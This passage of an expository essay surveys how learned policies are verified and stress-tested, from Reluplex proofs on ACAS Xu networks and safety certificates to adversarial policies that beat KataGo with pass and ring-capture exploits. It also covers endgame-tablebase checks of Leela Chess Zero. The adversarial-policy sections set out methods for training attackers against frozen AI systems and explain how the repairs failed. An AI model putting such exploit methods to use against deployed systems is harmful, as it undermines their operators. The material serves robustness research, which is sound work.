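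The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of the splitting. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, temporarily lets some units break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible ranges of other units, and after splitting about 10% of the units, it often found that the rest had only one possible case.

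Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which recommends turns instead of climbs and descents. The designers of ACAS Xu had computed a policy as a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

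The table shows some of the results.

| Claim | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good enough score if the intruder is far away and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours for the 41 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| The advice is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
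| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |
| The advice is never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. Another claim, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The value of a proof therefore depends on which claim is chosen.

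Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### What verification programs could handle by 2026

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 programs and 30 sets.

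The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of about two minutes, including the claim about strong turns that Reluplex couldn't settle.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the size of the input region also matters. The task in each problem about the large classifier is to determine whether slightly changing some pixels of one particular image can change its label, and in some problems only one pixel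 can change. A proof that the label cannot change covers infinitely many images that all look nearly the same.

The programs themselves can be wrong. One, ACT, reported proving all 200 claims about the vision transformers. The designers of that set had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organizers penalized ten of ACT's answers on other sets. They also penalized the winner once, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require each program to output a proof that another program can check.

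### From one decision to a whole flight

Proving that a network recommends a turn doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network recommends a second later. *Closed-loop* verification covers the controller and its environment together.

One approach follows a region of states forward in time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at a given moment as those the system can be in then if it began in a permitted starting state. A program computes which commands the network might give in the current region, uses the equations of motion to find where each command leads, and repeats this for every time step. If none of the resulting regions overlaps the unsafe one, the controller is safe for the period covered by those steps.

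Small overestimates accumulate from step to step. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre to either side of its lane's centre, and its controller halves the deviation every second. The steering correction is then between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. A program that doesn't track how the correction depends on the deviation adds the two ranges and calculates that the vehicle could be 1.5 metres off centre after a second, when the true maximum is 0.5 metres. After a few more steps, the computed region could extend off the road.

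*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability to verify two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 ACAS Xu networks themselves and worked backward from collisions, much as retrograde analysis works backward from finished games:

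1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each network could receive only a finite number of different inputs.
2. They divided all possible collisions into small regions and computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on the grid points in each earlier region and kept only the points where the networks would have given the command that led to the collision.
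4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a point where the aircraft were still more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

If tracing back from every region eventually leaves no earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If earlier states remain for any region, a finer grid may remove the problem or expose a real collision. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found cases in which the original networks also led to a collision without any rounding.

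Bak and Tran modelled the positions and velocities of two aircraft. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the controlled aircraft obeys every command immediately. These assumptions favour the networks, so finding a collision is strong evidence that the networks are unsafe. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be much weaker evidence that they are safe, because real intruders turn. Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system was safe under tighter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed.

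### Barrier and supermartingale certificates

A certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without following the system step by step. A *barrier certificate* for a policy is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every state s′ that can come next under the policy.

The system starts with B at or below 0 and no step can take it above 0, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

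This is often impossible if random disturbances have no firm limit, since a strong enough gust could push almost any vehicle off course. Researchers then use a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) uses supermartingales to bound the probability that a system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. A function V provides such a bound if:

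- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state, where β is greater than 1.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below β, its expected value after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a version of this result for systems that change continuously.

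Suppose a robot starts halfway along a walkway, with a ledge 10 steps to one side and a charging station 10 steps to the other. At each step, it moves toward the station with probability 2/3, and the wind pushes it toward the ledge with probability 1/3. Let k be its number of steps toward the ledge from the start, with negative numbers for steps toward the station, and let V = 1.5^k. The expected next value is

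(1/3) × 1.5^(k+1) + (2/3) × 1.5^(k−1) ≈ 0.944 × 1.5^k.

So V falls by about 5.6% on average at every step, and a single line of algebra shows this for every position on the walkway. V is 1 at the start and about 57.7 at the ledge, so the robot reaches the station safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/57.7, or 98.3%. The exact probability is about 99.9%, so the bound is valid but slightly low.

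For more complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. Like the Bellman equation, the conditions on V must hold in every state, and researchers can check them using the methods for pushing regions through networks. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) did this for a neural controller that balances a pendulum upright despite random disturbances.

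The systems being verified are still small. In the 2026 competition, the best programs settled all 12 problems about safety certificates for control tasks, but those tasks had only two to six state variables. Systems with more variables run into the curse of dimensionality.

The proof also applies only to the equations that describe the system. In another set of competition problems, about the stability of a simulated drone, a small neural network replaced the drone's equations of motion. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses models that represent uncertainty about their own parameters. Its method can search for the controller with the highest guaranteed probability of success, but the paper does not claim that this controller is optimal.

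### Markov chains and decision trees

If a task has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, fixing the policy turns it into a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic model checking* then calculates the probability of failure instead of estimating it from tests.

Suppose a delivery robot tries to cross a busy corridor. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, sends the robot back to try again with probability 0.09, and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. The overall crash probability p satisfies p = 0.01 + 0.09p, so it is about 0.011. A larger Markov chain has one such equation for each state, and a computer solves them together.

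The program only has to include states that the policy can reach, and it can treat a neural network as a black box by querying it for an action in each state. Tools such as PRISM and Storm can handle chains with millions of states, which is enough for a simplified warehouse but not for chess. The answer also depends on the probabilities in the model. If the true chance of a crash on each attempt is 0.02, the robot is about twice as dangerous as calculated.

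Another option is to replace the network with something easier to analyze. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. The tree maps each state to an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether a speed is above 2.

VIPER lets the current tree act, records the states it reaches and labels each with the action the neural policy would take. It then trains a new tree on all the recorded states, with more weight on those where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward, and repeats the process. It uses the tree's own runs because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the neural policy would have avoided.

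A tree with 1,000 endpoints divides all possible inputs into 1,000 boxes and assigns one action to each, so a checker can analyze the boxes one at a time. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. These proofs again assume exact equations for how the ball or the cart moves. They also apply only to the tree, so the developer has to use the tree instead of the network.

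Later work identified further limits of VIPER. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its trees can become too large for people to follow, and it works only for tasks with a fixed list of actions. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

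### Bounding the distance from optimal

None of these safety proofs shows how close a policy is to optimal. But sometimes we can bound the optimality gap without finding an optimal policy. A *relaxation*, an easier version of the task with some restrictions removed, gives an upper limit on the reward any policy could get. The optimality gap is at most the difference between that limit and the policy's own reward, which we can estimate by simulation.

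In *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) relaxed the rule that a decision-maker can't see the future. Suppose a player rolls a die and can either keep the result or roll once more and keep the second result. The player's policy of keeping only a 5 or a 6 earns 4.167 on average.

A player who knew both rolls in advance would always take the higher one and average 161/36, or about 4.472. No real player can average more, so the policy is at most 0.306 below optimal.

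A penalty for using knowledge of the future makes the bound tighter. Here, a player who rolls again has the second result minus 3.5 subtracted from their score. This penalty averages zero for a player who can't see the future, so it doesn't change any real policy's average score. But a player who knows both rolls now always scores 3.5 by rolling again. Their best score is the higher of the first roll and 3.5, which averages 4.25. The gap is therefore at most 0.083.

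This is the exact gap, because the optimal policy, which keeps a 4, 5 or 6, also earns 4.25. The penalty made the bound exact because 3.5 is the true average value of rolling again. In a large task, nobody knows the corresponding values, so researchers must build penalties from estimates. A poor penalty loosens the bound, but the bound stays valid as long as the penalty averages zero for players who can't see the future. Halving the penalty in the dice game, for example, raises the upper limit to 4.306.

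A program draws many random futures, finds the best decisions for each one with the penalty included, and averages the results. This requires an accurate simulator but not a list of every state. Brown and colleagues obtained tight bounds for managing inventory when the pattern of demand is unknown and for valuing financial options. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, point out that in many problems knowing the future helps so much that bounds without a good penalty are weak.

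Relaxation works especially well for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Every city on the trip needs two connections, so adding the lengths of each city's two shortest connections across all cities and halving the total gives a lower limit on the trip's length. For four cities at the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle, the limit is half of 4 × (3 + 4), or 14. The trip around the edge has length 14, so it is optimal.

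If the cities form two distant groups, this limit can leave out the journey between them. Solvers therefore require at least two connections to leave each group of cities, but add this requirement only for groups where the current relaxation violates it. With methods like these, researchers have proved that a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip is optimal. For 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world, Keld Helsgaun found a tour that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one. These results did not require listing every possible tour, even though there are far more tours than chess positions.

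### Why similar bounds don't work for chess

A travelling salesman tour that is 0.05% longer than the shortest one is nearly optimal in a useful sense. Chess has only three results, so if a policy secures a draw for White, the only useful upper bound is a proof that White can't force a win. A relaxation that gives White extra options or removes some of Black's will probably let White win. The upper bound is then a win, which is uninformative because no result is better than a win.

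Lowering the bound to a draw requires a proof that Black can at least draw against everything White might do. This proof is the half of a weak solution that nobody can compute.

Simulation doesn't provide the other number for chess either. A sample of rolls gives a good estimate of what the policy earns in the dice game, but what a chess policy guarantees depends on the opponent's best response to it, which may never appear in a sample of games. We could replace the opponent with one particular program and look for the best average score against it. But a player who knew all of that program's replies in advance would probably win almost every game, so the upper bound would again be close to a win.

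### Checking each answer instead of the policy

In some tasks, we don't need to judge the policy because we can check each answer before using it. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small part of it, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, uses a neural network to search for Lean proofs. Its search may be far from optimal, but this doesn't affect whether a finished proof is correct.

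Lean checks only the statement that someone wrote down. If the translation of a problem into Lean leaves out a condition, the proof may be correct but for a different problem. If the program fails to find a proof, the statement may still be true.

The same approach works when the requirements are precise and checking an answer takes little work. A program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, but it usually can't confirm that the timetable is the best possible without a separate bound.

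A *shield* can check each of a system's actions before it happens. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the policy's next action is to hold this speed for another second, the car will travel 20 metres before it can brake. The shield allows this only if the nearest obstacle is at least 60 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

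The safety proof covers only the shield, so it holds regardless of the neural network's size or mistakes. The proof requires a safe fallback in every state the shield allows, much as a barrier certificate requires each step to stay on the safe side. It also requires an accurate model of how the car behaves. If ice halves the braking power, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and the shield will let it get too close. A shield can also make a policy too cautious.

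Shields work best when the harm is easy to define and the system can predict it soon enough to prevent it. For an agent that operates a computer, a shield can block commands that delete files outside a certain folder. It can't reliably block misleading emails, because no precise rule identifies them. In chess, a program can easily reject illegal moves, but to reject every losing move it would need to know the value of the position after each move.

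## From 2019: opponents trained to find losing lines

Researchers can compute an exact best response to a policy in limit hold'em poker, but not in Go. A tester can instead train an opponent that approximates a best response. The tester freezes the policy under test, called the victim, and trains a second player, called the adversary, only to beat it.

Holding the victim's strategy fixed turns the game into a task with a single decision-maker, the adversary. The victim's replies become part of the environment, so the adversary can learn by ordinary trial and error.

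The adversary's gain beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, as with local best response, the simpler test for no-limit poker programs. Suppose a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, there are no draws, and the players take each colour equally often. The value then averages 0 over the two colours, and if the adversary wins a share w of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A win rate of 90% gives a bound of 0.8, out of a possible 1. A win rate below 50% gives no useful bound, because a copy of the victim would win half the games.

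### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Policies* on simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

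The runner's usual opponent stopped it in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the adversary's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but did worse than before against the usual blocker. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour wasn't enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

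The method didn't always work. In a sumo game where a player who falls over loses, the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims.

The 86% doesn't prove that the runner plays imperfectly, because nobody knows the value of this asymmetric game, and a perfect blocker might stop even a perfect runner that often. But if the runner and its usual blocker had been in a Nash equilibrium, no other blocker could have done better than 47% against this runner. Go avoids this ambiguity because the players can swap colours.

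Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary that they trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had, by lying down and tripping the runner.

### An approximate best response

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) combined this idea with AlphaZero's tree search. The search uses the adversary's network on the adversary's turns and takes the victim's moves from the victim's policy. In games with hidden cards, it also tracks how likely each possible hand is, as local best response does.

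Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on small games where they could compute exploitability exactly. Against policies fairly close to equilibrium, it found between 95% and 99.9% of the true value. It did less well against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, winning 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response had won 4,020 with the same four actions when it could not raise before the third betting round. The comparison is only approximate because Timbers and colleagues used a reconstruction of Slumbot, but their lower bound was probably far below the true exploitability.

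Two versions of AlphaZero for Go also faced trained adversaries. The stronger version won about 77% of its games against the weaker one, yet it looked more exploitable. The adversary won about 40% of its games against the stronger version and 20% against the weaker one.

Those figures turned out to be too low. The researchers next trained the adversary in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that searched one position per move and increasing the search to 800, and its win rate rose to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 90% was against AlphaZero without search, and that the win rate at 800 positions per move was 65%. Before the staged training, the adversary had won less than 50% of games at 800 positions per move, which gives no useful bound. A tester who stopped there would have had no proof of the weakness that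 better training later exposed.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They could run positions through its network, but their method didn't use the network's internal weights. Training went as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and loses almost every game. It still learns something from these losses, because it also practises predicting details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board.
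2. To choose a move, it searches a tree of possible continuations. On its own turns, the search uses its own network. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives.
3. Only the adversary's moves go into its training data, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. When it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

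The model of KataGo in step 2 is wrong whenever KataGo itself searches, because the search may change which move it plays. A more accurate version of the method runs KataGo's entire search at each of its simulated turns. If KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, the adversary then needs about 4,096 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version that needs less compute.

The first weakness they found was that KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo used count every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area is worth points only if it borders stones of a single colour. The adversary took a small corner for itself and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. A human would regard those stones as dead, but under these rules they kept KataGo from scoring the empty area around them.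 KataGo then passed, the adversary passed as well, and KataGo lost on points.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 days of work on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under the same rules that gave the adversary its wins, though the wins may look like a technicality. Wang and colleagues easily fixed the weakness by adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games.

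### The ring of stones

Training against the repaired program produced an adversary with a completely different approach. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. In Go, a connected group is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo fails to detect the threat to the ring, and the adversary captures all of it at once. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

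| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two results are for the repaired KataGo and the last two for the original. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and the adversary beat the original version 97.3% of the time at that setting. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

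Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without any help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

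### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs.

Elo ratings can't represent an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. If we rated it only on its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, its 97.3% score would put it about 620 points above KataGo and make it the strongest player in the world, while its games against amateurs alone would put it below them. Its rating in a mixed pool depends mainly on which opponents it plays.

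KataGo's own rating has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 knows the attack and wins 90% of the time, and KataGo beats everyone else. KataGo then loses 0.09% of its games, which barely affects its rating. If half of its opponents learn the attack, it loses 45% of its games with the same policy.

Wang and colleagues treated a cycle as evidence of a real exploit. Training KataGo for longer could also produce a program that beats the old version, but this would show only that the old version was imperfect, without revealing a specific weakness. They also mention an argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go have fewer such cycles at higher levels of skill, though their own result is a large exception.

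A perfect player can't be part of a cycle like this one. If a player wins more than half their games against KataGo while taking each colour equally often, KataGo isn't perfect, however badly that player does against other people.

### Did KataGo have to have a weakness?

Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo must have weak spots because "optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go". In other words, nobody can compute perfect play, so KataGo can't be playing perfectly. That conclusion is right, but it doesn't quite follow from the premise.

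A program could have learned a short rule for perfect play, like the one for Nim, without anyone being able to prove it. Better evidence that AlphaZero-type programs don't play perfectly comes from self-play, where they win with both colours. If they played perfectly, every game from the same starting position would have the same result.

Knowing that KataGo makes mistakes somewhere also wouldn't lead one to expect that an amateur-level player can beat it nearly every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the weak spots might be very hard to find, since self-play should already have removed the easy ones. Their result is surprising for how little it took to find a weakness and how large that weakness was.

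### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo version from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, with about half as much computation as they had already used. It won 47% of its games against the new version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, and 7 out of 40 when it searched 100,000.

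Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly:

- **More training on the known attack.** They attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had spent at least twice as long on positions from the ring attack.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Starting from an older KataGo, they trained it against the adversary, trained the adversary against the result, and continued for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.
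- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Perhaps it judges large rings badly because it can't easily see them as a whole. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players.

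None of the repairs stopped a newly trained adversary.

| Program under attack | New attack | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 positions | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
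| After nine rounds | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

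The other attacks in the table were all versions of the ring. Humans find them similar and about equally easy to avoid, but KataGo learned to handle each one without learning the general idea. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since playing only against copies of itself may never reward a program for exploring these positions.

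The repairs did make attacks harder. More search helped the program much more after nine rounds than it had helped the original, and the 42% is too low to give a useful bound on exploitability. But 42% is still a bad result against an adversary that otherwise plays weakly. Blocking one fixed attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

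A commenter discussing the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could remove, or that there might always be another exploit, however many are fixed. The 2024 results look more like the second possibility, at least for the repairs tried so far. But nine rounds isn't very many, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

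*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which finds failures with a quality-diversity search instead of training an opponent. The search collects many different situations and keeps the ones that cause the policy the most trouble. It is faster than training an adversary with tree search, and it works on any kind of policy. A faster search could supply the larger collection of attacks, but the work compares MADRID with the Go attacks only as a method and doesn't report a repaired KataGo.

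### When the search finds nothing

In a two-player zero-sum game, an adversary that wins enough games with both colours shows that the victim doesn't play perfectly. This doesn't hold for tasks where the players share some goals. Gleave and colleagues point out that even an optimal driving policy may be exploitable, since another driver can force it to brake by driving recklessly. A crash caused by a trained adversary therefore doesn't prove that a better policy exists.

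An adversary that loses proves much less, because its own training may have failed. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the adversary from round nine beat every version, including those three. Without that result, the three programs might have seemed robust. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

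Some weaknesses are practically impossible to find with this kind of search. For example, a Go program could play perfectly except that it resigns if its opponent's first 20 moves match a secret list. A best response would win every game. But with about 300 choices per move, there are around 3.5 × 10^49 possible sequences, and an adversary that gets 19 moves right receives no more reward than one that gets none right. Training would almost certainly fail to find the list, so the measured lower bound on exploitability would be 0 when the true value is 1.

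I think a failed attack still provides some evidence. If a method has found weaknesses in many similar programs but finds none in a new one after ten times the effort, the new program is probably harder to exploit by that method. Tseng and colleagues define one of their measures of robustness similarly, as the amount of computation needed to train a successful adversary. A better attack that needs less computation can overturn such an estimate at any time.

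### Losses that hardly ever happen

One could argue that these weaknesses matter little in practice. People had used KataGo since 2019 as a sparring partner and to analyse their games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before. If a program goes wrong only in positions that ordinary players never reach, its average results are a good guide to how useful it is.

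This seems right when nobody is looking for the weakness, or when a loss does little harm. A professional who uses KataGo to study openings will rarely see it build a doomed ring, and can ignore its advice if it does. Strange behavior is also much less dangerous when it is random than when someone has optimized it. The robot experiments offer some support for this, since opponents that behaved randomly almost never beat the runner.

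The reply fails once somebody has a reason to search for losing lines. The ring attack worked even without access to the program being attacked. The adversary had trained only on KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players did far better with the same idea and beat several programs whose networks they had never examined. These results weaken the suggestion by Timbers and colleagues that limited access to a program might make it unrealistic for an attacker to probe it, in which case ordinary results would deserve more weight. Freezing a policy makes the problem worse, since every copy has the same weakness and the same attack will keep working.

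## From 2021: learned players compared with exact answers

When researchers know the exact value of every position, they can count a policy's mistakes by checking its move in each position against an oracle, such as an endgame tablebase or an exact solver. An adversary that finds no weakness doesn't provide this count.

An early comparison involved awari, a game in which players move seeds around a board with pits. Romein and Bal solved awari in 2002 and used the solution to check two of the best programs. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that people had assumed both programs were almost perfect, but the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

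### What counts as a mistake

The chess studies count a move as a mistake only if it worsens the result, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. A slow win counts the same as a fast one. Lost positions don't test the player, because no move can make the result worse. Neither do the many other positions where every legal move leads to the same result.

Researchers test the network and the search of an AlphaZero-type program separately. They first take the move that the network alone gives the highest probability. Then they let the program search with a fixed number of simulations, each of which normally adds one position to the search tree.

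A program with no mistakes in this sense could still fail to win. With a king and rook against a king, White can often move the rook back and forth between two safe squares. Each of these moves keeps the position winning, but White never delivers mate. Proving that a policy wins also requires evidence of progress, such as a falling number of moves to mate.

### Leela Chess Zero in small endings

In 2021, Haque, Wei and Müller's *On the Road to Perfection?* tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero on nine endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings. The test included every position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million. It compared a strong network, the best of its series up to May 2021, with a weak one from early in training.

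In a 2021 master's thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque added the five-piece ending of king, queen and rook against king and queen. The full ending was too large to test, so Haque drew 1% of the positions at random. This gave 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws in which a mistake was possible. The table shows how often Leela made a mistake.

| Network and simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one ending) |
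|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no search | 1.1% | 10.0% | – |
| Weak, 400 | 0.02% | 0.83% | – |
| Strong, no search | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| Strong, 400 | 0 | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| Strong, 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| Strong, 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With more training or more search, the networks made mistakes much less often. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 232,000. In the five-piece ending, it made about one in 3,600. Part of that difference may be because Haque wanted a difficult five-piece ending. But in the same ending without the rook, Leela made only 6 mistakes in 2.1 million positions, so adding the rook made mistakes about 95 times as frequent.

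Error rates were above average in some kinds of position. In queen against rook, where draws are rare, the strong network without search chose a wrong move in 2% of the drawn positions but only 0.15% of the won ones. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by decision depth, which for a win is the number of half-moves to mate and for a draw is the longest mate that a losing move would allow. The network made the most mistakes at depths with few positions, even when mate was close.

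This fits the idea that a network learns common kinds of positions better than rare ones. But a kind that is rare in the tablebase may be common in training games, and nobody in the study counted how often each kind came up there. In a later talk, Haque and colleagues reported that adding even a small search removed every mistake at decision depths below 35.

### Search that corrects and search that misleads

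Leela's search averages the network's estimates over the positions it examines, so it may miss a win until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In one example, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. Both sides then race to promote, and White promotes first and wins Black's new queen with a series of checks.

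The decisive check comes on the 15th half-move. The network evaluates White's position after it at more than 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the early positions in this line as close to a draw. Without search, the network chose the pawn move. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela chose a king move that only draws. It returned to the pawn move at about 2,700 simulations, once the search had reached the winning checks.

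Leela took longer to find a winning move in another position, where a black rook is checking the white king and White has a pawn one step from promotion. Two king moves win and a third only draws. The network ranked the drawing move above both winning moves and evaluated the resulting position at 0.91, almost a certain win. Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move, which would take about 0.15 seconds at AlphaZero's chess search speed.

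In one position from the five-piece ending, Haque found that Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations. It then preferred drawing moves until simulation 80,187, when it settled on a different winning move. A tester who doubled the search budget from 400 simulations to 800 and then 1,600 would have seen no sign that more search could help.

The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 half-moves, yet both the network alone and the search immediately chose a winning first move. The length of the win therefore doesn't by itself explain why these positions are hard.

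### Stockfish makes different mistakes

Stockfish uses a much smaller and faster network than Leela's and relies more on searching many positions. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller set both programs to an Elo rating of about 2,850 and compared the moves they chose without search in endings with three to five pieces. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32% and 1.07%.

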